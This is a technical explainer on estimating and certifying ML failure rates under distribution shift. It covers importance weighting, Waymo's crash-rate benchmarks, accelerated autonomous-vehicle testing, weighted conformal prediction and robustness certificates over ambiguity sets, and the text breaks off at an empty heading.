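Suppose testers run the invented pedestrian detector on 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them at night. It misses 9 by day and 20 at night, so the raw miss rate is 0.29%. To estimate the rate for the taxi fleet, the assessor gives each test a weight. Night-time pedestrians make up 40% of deployment and 10% of the tests, so each night test gets a weight of 4, and each daytime test gets 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The 9 daytime misses then count as 6 and the 20 night-time misses as 80. The total is 86 misses in 10,000, or 0.86%, which matches the rate calculated earlier for this fleet.

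Importance weighting does this for individual inputs. If t(d) is the frequency of demand d in the test profile and p(d) its frequency in deployment, the weight is the likelihood ratio w(d) = p(d)/t(d). After N tests, the estimate of Q is

(1/N) × Σ w(dᵢ) × f(dᵢ), summed over the tests.

This estimate is unbiased because the test frequencies cancel. A random test is demand d with probability t(d), so the expected value of each term is

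Σ t(d) × (p(d)/t(d)) × f(d) = Σ p(d) × f(d) = Q.

Sometimes the assessor knows the weights only up to a common factor. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the usual remedy, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of N. This "self-normalised" estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as N grows.

### 5,000 tests or 2,500?

Weighted tests usually carry less information than the same number of tests drawn from deployment, because a few of them have most of the weight. The standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

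(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the detector, the weights add up to 9,000 × 2/3 + 1,000 × 4 = 10,000, and their squares to 9,000 × 4/9 + 1,000 × 16 = 20,000. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 20,000 = 5,000. The worst-case zero-failure bound is instead based on the number of tests divided by the largest weight, or 10,000 / 4 = 2,500. If the detector had passed every test, the 95% bound would be 0.06% with 5,000 tests and 0.12% with 2,500.

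The two numbers assume different things about where failures occur. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the effective sample size by treating the size of the errors as unrelated to the weights. For the detector, that would mean failing equally often by day and at night. The worst-case bound allows for all the failures happening at night. A detector that misses 0.15% of pedestrians at night and none by day has a miss rate of 0.06% in the taxi fleet. It would have a 22% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so a bound of 0.06% does not have 95% confidence.

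Discarding daytime tests at random until the mix matches the taxi fleet's, a method known as rejection sampling, would also leave 2,500 tests. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) shows that the effective sample size is never smaller than the number of tests rejection sampling leaves.

This detector is close to the worst case, since most of its misses happen at night. The estimate of 0.86% has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, about the same as 2,700 tests drawn from the taxi fleet would give. An effective sample of 5,000 would imply 0.13 points, which understates the error. An assessor who has seen enough failures can avoid this mistake by calculating the standard error from the weighted results themselves. If there are no failures, the estimate and its standard error are both zero whatever the weights, and the assessor needs the worst-case bound.

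### What reweighting requires

Reweighting requires every kind of demand in deployment to occur in the tests. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) gives a slightly weaker condition, that the test frequency must be above zero wherever a failure can occur in use. Suppose 5% of the taxi fleet's pedestrians appear in snow, the detector misses a tenth of those, and the tests include no snow. If the other pedestrians keep the same mix of day and night, the true miss rate is 1.32%, but the weighted estimate is about 0.82%. An attentive assessor can detect the problem because the weights average 0.95 instead of 1. The self-normalised estimate removes this warning sign by scaling the weights back up, and it gives 0.86%.

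The ratios must also be accurate. If the assessor puts the taxi fleet's night share at 30% instead of 40%, the estimate falls from 0.86% to 0.67%, and running more tests will not correct the error. For whole images, the assessor can train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. With equally large samples, an image with an 80% chance of coming from deployment gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. At 95% the weight is 19, so small errors in probabilities near 100% can change the estimate a great deal.

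Even exact ratios help little when test and deployment inputs differ in many ways at once. Suppose 20 independent features each multiply the weight by 1.5 or 0.5, equally often in the tests. One such feature reduces the effective sample size to 80% of the number of tests, but all 20 reduce it to 1.2%, or about 115 of 10,000 tests. The largest possible weight is about 3,300, so the worst-case bound uses an effective sample size of only about three.

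Finally, the correct answer for each input must be the same in testing and deployment, because weights cannot correct for concept shift. Suppose the testers required the detector to report pedestrians within 40 metres, but the taxi company requires 60. If this turns 1% of the night pictures from passes into misses, the true miss rate rises to 1.26%, while the weighted estimate stays at 0.86%.

Weighting by class also requires the failure rate within each class to be the same in deployment as in testing. If more pedestrians push bicycles and the night-time miss rate doubles, as in the earlier example, the taxi fleet's true miss rate is 1.66%, even though the weights for day and night are correct.

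### How Waymo adjusts the human crash rate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses this kind of weighting to compare its cars with human drivers. Its taxis drive in different places and at different hours from most private cars, so it reweights the human crash record to match its mileage. The human record corresponds to the test results here, and Waymo's mileage to the operational profile.

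Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed at Waymo. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculate the human crash rate in each cell, and average the rates in proportion to Waymo's miles:

adjusted benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crashes per mile in cell) / total Waymo miles.

This is the same as weighting each human crash by a likelihood ratio, which is its cell's share of Waymo's miles divided by that cell's share of human miles. With Waymo's mileage up to June 2024, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%, compared with 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. For crashes with serious injuries, it raised the human rate by 47% in San Francisco but did not clearly change it in Los Angeles.

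At first the adjustment made the benchmark harder for Waymo to beat. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less than elsewhere in the city, so the adjusted benchmark was below the county average. The benchmark rose above the average as the service spread to the busier north-east.

Chen and colleagues separately adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, using human crashes and mileage from 2016. The last column of the table compares the human rate of airbag-deployment crashes with its average over the whole day.

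| Time | Waymo's share of miles | Human share of miles | Weight | Relative crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 6–9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 9 am–3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 3:30–6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 6:30 pm–3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.7 | 1.52 |

Multiplying each of Waymo's shares by the matching relative crash rate and adding the products gives 1.15, close to the published multiplier of 1.16. The adjustment was smaller for other kinds of crash, and it slightly lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes.

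The newest study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusts for place, hour and day of the week together. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 69% to 75%, so most of it does not depend on the reweighting.

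Night driving explains much of the adjustment. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), 1.5% of human mileage falls between midnight and 4 am, when human crash rates are about two to six times the average. The overnight share of Waymo's mileage is about four times as large. By the paper's estimate, Waymo avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

Waymo's Safety Impact page has the latest totals, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark is adjusted for place but not for time of day, and adjusting for time of day would probably raise it further.

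The coverage condition is easy to meet when human data are reweighted to match Waymo's driving. Only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles in the 2024 study were in cells without human mileage data, and Chen and colleagues left them out. Waymo's record could not be reweighted to predict what would happen if its cars replaced every human driver in Los Angeles County and Maricopa County (which includes Phoenix), because the cars had driven in only parts of each county.

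### What remains unmatched

An independent study reached a similar result with less adjustment. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same urban areas. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 and excluded motorways, but could not match the time of day or the type of vehicle.

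They also list other differences that the available data do not allow them to correct:

- **Speed limits.** Of Waymo's crashes, 48% happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may simply drive more on slow roads, but nobody has the mileage figures to check.
- **Empty cars.** In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes the car had nobody in it, so fewer people could be injured.
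- **Bad drivers.** The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car can do better than this average without driving as well as a careful person.

In response to the point about empty cars, Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that Waymo should compare its cars with newer vehicles that have better driver-assistance systems. An earlier study of insurance claims, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than vehicles from 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than vehicles of all ages, so vehicle age explains little of the difference in claims.

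Weather is another gap, because Waymo's cars do not operate in very heavy rain or fog and there are no records of how many miles people drive in them. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid if the driving conditions differ.

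These factors could account for the whole difference in injury crashes only if together they made the human benchmark 5.6 times too high. That seems unlikely, though they could well change the exact percentage. The same check is impossible for most of Waymo's competitors. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, know of no other company that has published both in enough detail.

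### Testing hard cases on purpose

Testers can also choose a mismatched test profile deliberately. Crashes are so rare that simulating ordinary traffic mostly produces uneventful driving. Testers can make dangerous situations more common in the simulator, record the crashes, and use the weights to calculate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

Suppose one lane change in 10,000 is a risky cut-in, and an automated car crashes in 1% of those and in no others. Its crash probability is one in a million per lane change, so a tester would need about 100 million random lane changes to see 100 crashes. If half of the simulated lane changes are risky cut-ins, 20,000 lane changes are enough. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million.

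In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used a model of human lane changes based on recorded driving in Michigan. They made risky cut-ins more frequent, simulated an automated vehicle's responses, and reweighted the results to correct for the higher frequency. This made the evaluation about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster.

The effective sample size misleads here too, but in the opposite direction. In the invented example it is about 10,000, although the estimate is as precise as one from 100 million random lane changes. The formula does not account for the fact that all the crashes happen in the tests with tiny weights.

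The method depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million ordinary lane changes, which doubles its true crash rate. The 10,000 ordinary simulations have a 99% chance of missing these crashes, which leaves the estimate at about half the true rate. If one such crash occurs, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling may be inaccurate when the number of tests is strictly limited.

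Oversampling doesn't make a worst-case bound easier to obtain either. If the car passed all 20,000 simulations, the largest weight of 2 would give a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, or 300 in a million.

Researchers limit these problems by changing as little of the traffic as possible. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) alters only the variables that matter most for a crash and leaves the others at their natural frequencies, so they do not affect the weights. The driving test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) changes the behaviour of one nearby vehicle and mixes its natural manoeuvres with dangerous ones. If natural behaviour makes up a tenth of the mixture, the weight of a single manoeuvre cannot exceed 10.

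### Weighted conformal prediction

The same weights can correct a network's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a set or range that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer measures the network's error on labelled calibration inputs that were not used in training. For 90% coverage, the margin around a new answer is roughly the 90th percentile of those errors.

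Suppose a network estimates the distance to each pedestrian, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 2 metres by day and from 0 to 6 metres at night. If a tenth of the calibration pictures were taken at night, the 90% margin is 1.93 metres. In the taxi fleet, where 40% of the pictures are taken at night, the true distance is within that margin of the estimate only 71% of the time.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the correction, which weights each calibration error by its likelihood ratio before finding the margin. In the example, the margin grows to 4.5 metres and average coverage returns to 90%. That average combines 100% coverage of pedestrians by day with only 75% at night.

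Weighted conformal prediction has the same conditions as importance weighting. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the theorem, which requires that the calibration data cover every kind of input in deployment and that the relation between inputs and answers stay fixed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the weighting to label shift, where the class frequencies change instead.

The calculation also uses the new input's own weight. With 1,000 calibration inputs whose weights average 1, a new input with a weight above 111 gets an infinite 90% margin. This is a useful safeguard because the calibration data contain almost nothing like that input, but it works only if the estimated weight is about right.

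Weighting also makes coverage less reliable for any particular calibration sample. The 90% guarantee is an average over many possible samples, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size, so actual coverage varies more from sample to sample.

A guarantee for the one sample at hand can again carry a large worst-case penalty. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Those ratios imply that the region holds about 0.05% of calibration inputs and 1% of deployment inputs. The effective sample size is still about 83% of the original, but a bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the sample were 21 times smaller. The paper therefore also studies methods that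 cap the ratio. An assessor can also leave the region out and count every input from it as a failure, as with the rare cells earlier, which loosens the guarantee by about one percentage point.

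## How can one guarantee cover a whole set of input distributions?

Reweighting works when the assessor can describe the deployment distribution. Often the assessor knows only that deployment will resemble the tests to some extent. An ambiguity set makes this precise. It contains every input distribution that the guarantee has to cover, and the assessor looks for the worst one:

worst-case failure probability = the highest Q under any distribution in the set.

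Suppose the hypothetical pedestrian detector may be used in any fleet where at most 40% of pedestrians appear at night. Its miss rate rises with the night share, so the worst case is a 40% share, as in the taxi fleet, where the miss rate is 0.86%. The worst case is harder to calculate when the assessor cannot list the classes that matter and can only limit how far the deployment distribution may differ from the test distribution.

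Most research on ambiguity sets is about training. In distributionally robust optimisation, developers choose the model whose worst-case performance across the set is best. For example, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) presents a way to train models to do well on every sufficiently large part of the population. An assessor only has to evaluate a finished model, which is much easier. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) points out that each step of Duchi et al.'s training procedure involves a problem with n² variables for n examples, or 100 million variables for 10,000 examples. The evaluation method Li et al. propose works for any fixed model.

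### Sets that limit changes in frequency

Suppose each demand either passes or fails, and let q be the failure probability under the test profile. The worst-case failure probability then depends on q and on how the assessor measures the distance between the two distributions.

If the total variation is at most d, the frequency of any set of inputs differs by at most d between testing and deployment. The inputs on which the system fails are one such set, so

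Q ≤ q + d.

Deployment reaches this limit if a share d of demands moves from inputs that pass to inputs that fail.

The assessor can instead assume that no input is more than S times as frequent in deployment as in testing. Every failure then counts at most S times, so

Q ≤ S × q.

The earlier bound for mismatched demand classes is the same rule applied to known classes.

Chi-square divergence limits the likelihood ratios on average. They always average 1 over the test profile, and the divergence r is their variance. If w is the likelihood ratio of a test input and f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then Q − q is the average of (w − 1)(f − q) over the test profile. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of f, so

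Q ≤ q + √(r × q(1 − q)).

The 2025 paper *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that, for a family of smooth divergences, the standard deviation determines how fast the worst case rises as the set of input distributions starts to grow. A divergence of 1 is a substantial shift because it halves the effective sample size.

### Why rare failures suffer most

The table shows the worst case for three systems.

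| Ambiguity set | q = 10% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio up to 10 | 100% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-square divergence up to 1 | 40% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Total variation up to 0.1 | 20% | 10.1% | 10% |

A total variation shift of d = 0.1 can double a failure probability of 10%, but it can multiply one of 0.1% by 101. In the second case, the inputs that cause failures make up only 0.1% of the tests, so a shift that is moderate overall can make them far more frequent by moving a tenth of all demands onto them. To keep the worst case for this system at or below 0.2%, the assessor would have to show that d is at most 0.001.

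Chi-square divergence has the same weakness in a milder form. In its worst case for q = 0.1%, failing inputs become about 33 times as frequent and all others become 3% less frequent. Only the likelihood-ratio limit keeps the bound proportional to q, but it is a stronger assumption because it must hold for every kind of input, including the rare ones for which the assessor has the least evidence.

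A likelihood-ratio or chi-square limit also excludes inputs that could never occur in the tests, because their likelihood ratio is infinite. A total variation limit can allow some of these inputs. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that most of the literature uses a restricted version of the total variation set, which allows no new inputs. It also relates the total variation set to Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction of the data can come from any distribution. The choice between the restricted and unrestricted sets matters most when the system never fails on the test profile, so that q = 0. The restricted worst case is then 0, while the unrestricted one is d, because every new input might cause a failure.

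Total variation also covers concept shift if the assessor measures it over pairs of inputs and correct answers. The new blood-pressure threshold changes 8% of diagnoses, so the total variation is 0.08, and the bound allows for the extra errors.

### The worst subpopulation

Li and colleagues make the likelihood-ratio set easier to picture by expressing a ratio, such as 10, as a share of the population, such as a tenth. They ask how badly a model could perform on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the test population. No input can be more than 1/α times as frequent in such a subpopulation as in the whole, so the worst case is at most q/α. For q = 0.1% and α = 20%, this bound is 0.5%.

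That figure is too pessimistic for most purposes, because it allows for a subpopulation assembled from the individual failures. Li and colleagues therefore let the assessor choose core attributes, such as age or income, and define subpopulations only by those. If μ(Z) is the failure rate among demands with attributes Z, the worst-case failure rate is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the population where μ(Z) is highest. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk.

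Suppose the only core attribute of the pedestrian detector's inputs is day or night, and a tenth of the test pedestrians appear at night. The worst fifth of the population then consists of all the night-time pedestrians and an equal number of daytime ones, and its miss rate is

(0.1 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1%) / 0.2 = 1.05%.

The cruder limit q/α gives 0.29% / 0.2, or 1.45%.

The assessor can also start from the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest α that satisfies it. For a limit of 0.5%, that α is 47.5%. In the worst subpopulation of that size, 21% of pedestrians appear at night, which is the same limit on the night share as before. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. A small value is good because it means that even small groups stay within the failure limit.

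The method improves on a list of predefined groups by considering combinations of attributes. Li and colleagues found that the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied significantly between groups defined by age and race together. They suggest choosing α based on the size of the smallest group that matters. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or older makes up 5% of patients.

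Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, so Li and colleagues estimate it. They split the data, use one part to fit a model that predicts failures from the attributes, and calculate the tail average on the other part, with a correction for errors in the fitted model. If failures are rare, the model has few examples to learn from. The 29 misses among 10,000 pedestrians are enough to distinguish the miss rate by day from the rate at night, but not to estimate the rate for every combination of hour, weather and clothing.

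### A certificate from samples alone

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use a different measure of distance, which leads to a guarantee for any model whose loss has a known maximum. The assessor needs only test results and no knowledge of the network's internals. The measure is the Hellinger distance H. With t(d) for the frequency of demand d in testing and p(d) for its frequency in deployment,

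H² = 1 − Σ √(t(d) × p(d)), summed over all demands.

H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

For simple failures, the bound follows from geometry. The square roots of a distribution's frequencies form a vector of length 1, because their squares add up to 1. If the Hellinger distance is at most ρ, the angle b between the test vector and the deployment vector satisfies cos b ≥ 1 − ρ². The failing inputs account for a share q of the test vector's squared length, so this vector makes an angle a with the passing inputs, where sin² a = q. At worst, deployment turns the vector straight towards the failing inputs by the full angle b, which gives

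Q ≤ sin²(a + b), where cos b = 1 − ρ².

For q = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, the angles are 1.8 and 8.1 degrees, and the bound is 3.0%. Once the sum of the angles reaches 90 degrees, the bound is 100% and is uninformative. Weber and colleagues derive a more general formula that uses the mean and variance of any bounded loss and gives the same bound for simple failures.

Like total variation, a Hellinger limit allows a small share of completely new inputs. At ρ = 0.1, up to 2% of demands can be new, and the bound counts them all as failures, so even a system with q = 0.0001% has a worst case of 2%.

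Weber and colleagues calculated certificates for large networks, including an image classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and language models for restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They describe the ImageNet result as the first useful guarantee of its kind at that scale. To check the bounds, they generated 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and the review data. The measured errors stayed within the certified bounds and well below the upper one. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the certificate also covers many other kinds of shift.

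The bound was much closer to the actual error rate in a test with coloured digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the network learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If the network is right on every original digit and wrong on every swapped one, the bound equals the error rate. In that case, with 10% swapped digits, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and both are 10%.

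Using the certificate for a real deployment requires a limit on ρ, the distance between the test and deployment distributions. When the shift is a change in known class frequencies, the assessor can calculate this distance directly, but Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from complete inputs, such as images, remains largely an open problem.

### Distances between inputs

All these measures ignore how similar two different inputs are. Suppose a new camera makes every picture slightly brighter, so that no picture from the old camera could have come from the new one. The total variation and Hellinger distances are then both 1, just as they would be if the new pictures showed something else. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) states that sets based on some divergences, including the chi-square form above, leave out too many relevant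 distributions.

The Wasserstein distance takes the similarity between inputs into account. It is the smallest average distance that the inputs of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If the new camera raises every picture's brightness by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1.

A limit ε on this distance is useful only if the assessor knows how close the passing inputs are to failures. Suppose the system passes every test, but a tenth of the inputs are only 0.05 away from an input on which it fails, while the others are 1 away. With ε = 0.01, the worst shift first moves that tenth onto failing inputs, which uses 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the limit. The remaining 0.005 can move another 0.5% of inputs onto failures, so the failure probability rises from 0% to 10.5%.

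Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use a general formula for this calculation in their audits of whether classifiers treat groups fairly:

worst case = the minimum, over λ ≥ 0, of λε + average of [max over x′ of (f(x′) − λ × distance from x to x′)].

The average runs over the test inputs x, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. In the example, the best λ is 1, which gives 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.105, the same 10.5%.

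For a neural network, nobody knows the distance to the nearest failure for every input, and finding the maximum over x′ is hard, so researchers usually rely on a limit on how fast the loss can change. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) multiplies a proven limit on the model's sensitivity by the Wasserstein radius. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) obtains a certificate from a version of the formula above, but Weber and colleagues note that it is practical only for small, smooth networks. Neither approach applies directly to a failure probability, because f jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a failure region, so its rate of change has no limit.

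### Randomised models

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) solve this problem in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* by changing the model so that it adds random noise to each input before the network processes it. An input near a failure region then fails with some probability between 0 and 1, and this probability changes gradually with the input.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

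1. Two inputs at distance s produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies. Their failure probabilities can differ by at most the total variation between the clouds, which is at most some function ψ(s).
2. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, one can pair the test inputs with deployment inputs so that the average distance within pairs is at most ε.
3. The curve ψ never bends upwards, so the average of ψ(s) over the pairs is at most ψ(ε). Q can therefore rise by at most ψ(ε).

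For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 × σ)), where erf is the error function. For small shifts, this is about 0.4 × ε/σ. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.08, so a model with 90% accuracy keeps at least 82%. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the network and only one noisy copy of each input.

Kumar and colleagues can choose a distance measure that suits the expected change. For colour shifts, they count how many times the red, green and blue intensities would have to be doubled or halved. A 7% increase in red alone is a shift of at most 0.1, even if it changes every pixel. They certified a CIFAR-10 classifier against shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, using 100,000 samples and about 25 seconds of computing time per certificate. One version, which picks a colour channel at random, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% regardless of the size of the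 colour shift.

They also certified accuracy against an attacker who may alter pictures by a limited amount on average. Such an attacker can make all the changes to pictures that are easily misclassified when altered and leave the rest alone. The certified accuracy was still far above the measured accuracy of an undefended network under attack.

The guarantee does not apply to the original network, so the developer has to deploy the randomised model, and the noise can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. For rare failures, the added term is as restrictive as the total variation bound, so ε must be below about 0.0025 × σ to keep the term to 0.1 percentage points or less.

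The set also leaves out many ordinary shifts. Kumar and colleagues keep each input's correct answer fixed by assigning an infinite distance to any change in it. Ehyaei and colleagues, who make the same assumption, show that every distribution in the set then has the same class frequencies as the tests. The colour distance is also infinite between different scenes, so the set contains recoloured versions of the original pictures but no change in how often each scene occurs. Kumar and colleagues say that predefined distances may not suit more complicated changes, such as those in weather or user preferences.

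### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss over all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the observed data, without requiring a smooth loss or added noise. The method first finds the most that the loss can grow when any one data point moves by a distance of at most s. It then takes the lowest concave curve that never falls below this growth. The worst-case loss is at most the measured loss plus the height of the curve at s = ε.

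In the earlier example, moving an input by 0.05 can turn a pass into a failure. The curve is therefore a straight line that reaches 1 at a distance of 0.05. Its height at ε = 0.01 is 0.2, so the certificate is 20%, while the exact worst case is 10.5%. Chu also gives a lower limit on the worst case, which is 2.9% here.

The curve depends on the most fragile data point. If one input in 10,000 were 0.05 away from a failure and all others were 1 away, the exact worst case would fall to 1.0%, but the certificate would still be 20%. A single fragile test image can therefore make the certificate useless for a claim about rare failures.

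Concave certificates work better for losses that grow quickly at first and then level off, because the concave curve can flatten while a bound based on the maximum slope keeps rising in a straight line. Calculating the growth exactly is usually impossible for a large network, so Chu adds up looser limits layer by layer. In an experiment with 1,000 points on Madrid's road network, a neural network with two layers of 16 neurons predicted travel times to the city centre. The new certificate was tighter than the one based on maximum slope, and more stable during training than an estimate from the local slope, which is not a true upper bound. The experiment concerned prediction errors in a small network, so it provides little evidence about failure probabilities in a large image classifier.

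### Naming what may change

A set of distributions defined by a distance includes every shift of a given size, even absurd ones. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) instead lets the assessor specify which mechanisms may change and by how much, while everything else stays fixed.

Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the original data, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A new hospital may test more or fewer people, so the assessor adds a number δ to the log odds of a test. With δ between −2 and 2, the share of healthy patients tested ranges from 5% to 73%, and the share of sick patients tested from 27% to 95%. At every δ, sick patients remain more likely to be tested than healthy ones. By contrast, a worst-case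 method based on 20% subpopulations would take as its worst case a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

For each value of δ, the assessor can estimate the failure rate by importance weighting. Searching for the worst combination of many such parameters is difficult, however, and the search tends to find places where the estimate is high by chance. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the failure rate near the original distribution by

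Q(δ) ≈ q + g × δ + ½ × h × δ²,

where g and h are the slope and curvature at δ = 0. Both can be estimated from the original test data without any weights. With several parameters, g becomes a vector and h a matrix, and fast algorithms find the worst δ within a given radius.

For the pedestrian detector, raising the share of pedestrians at night from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds of night by 6, so δ = ln 6, or 1.79. The slope is 0.171 percentage points and the curvature is 0.137, which gives an estimated miss rate of 0.82%. The true miss rate is 0.86%, so the approximation is close but too low to serve as an upper bound.

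Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for how attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur together. The worst shift the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, close to the 86.3% it predicted. A search with importance weights took about 200 times as long and found a shift that lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, although it predicted 82.1%.

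The method cannot introduce new kinds of input, and it assumes that the distribution of pictures for any given set of face attributes stays the same. Thams and colleagues warn that the result may be too optimistic if the assessor leaves out an important change.

### Adding sampling error

So far q has been the true failure probability under the test profile, but an assessor has only test results. For the frequency-based sets, the assessor can replace q with its upper confidence bound, because each formula rises with q until it reaches 100%. After 3,000 failure-free tests, q is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, Q is below 1% for all distributions with likelihood ratios up to 10, below 3.3% for all those with chi-square divergence up to 1, and below 10.1% for all those with total variation up to 0.1. Covering many distributions at once requires no further correction,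 because all these bounds hold whenever the bound on q holds.

Weber and colleagues instead use general inequalities for the mean and variance. These work for any bounded loss but give loose limits when failures are rare. After 3,000 failure-free tests, Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the mean, gives a 95% upper limit of 2.2% on q, 22 times the limit from the zero-failure formula. Kumar and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to get a lower limit on accuracy, then subtract ψ(ε) from it. When there are no failures, Clopper–Pearson agrees with the zero-failure formula.

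Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, account for both distribution shift and sampling error in a statistical test for clinical trials that reuse patient data from an earlier trial. They define the distance between a "no" and a "yes" outcome as 1, so a shift of at most ρ can raise a success rate of m to at most m + ρ, or 100% if that is lower. They subtract the largest bias that such shifts could cause from the treatment's estimated benefit, then check whether the remainder is large compared with its sampling error.

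Some Wasserstein methods, including Chu's, centre the set of distributions on the test sample. The radius must cover both the shift and the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from. With N samples in n dimensions, that distance shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n). Halving it takes about 1,000 times as many samples in 10 dimensions, and 2^784 times as many for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a single number, the accuracy on the test profile, and applying the shift afterwards.

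For a parametric set with known classes, the assessor can calculate a confidence bound for each class. In the earlier tests, the detector missed 9 of 9,000 pedestrians in daytime and 20 of 1,000 at night. The 97.5% upper confidence limits on the miss rates are 0.19% for daytime and 3.1% for night. If at most 40% of pedestrians appear at night, the overall miss rate is below 0.6 × 0.19% + 0.4 × 3.1%, or about 1.3%, with at least 95% confidence.

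None of these confidence levels includes the risk that deployment lies outside the set.

### One shift, several guarantees

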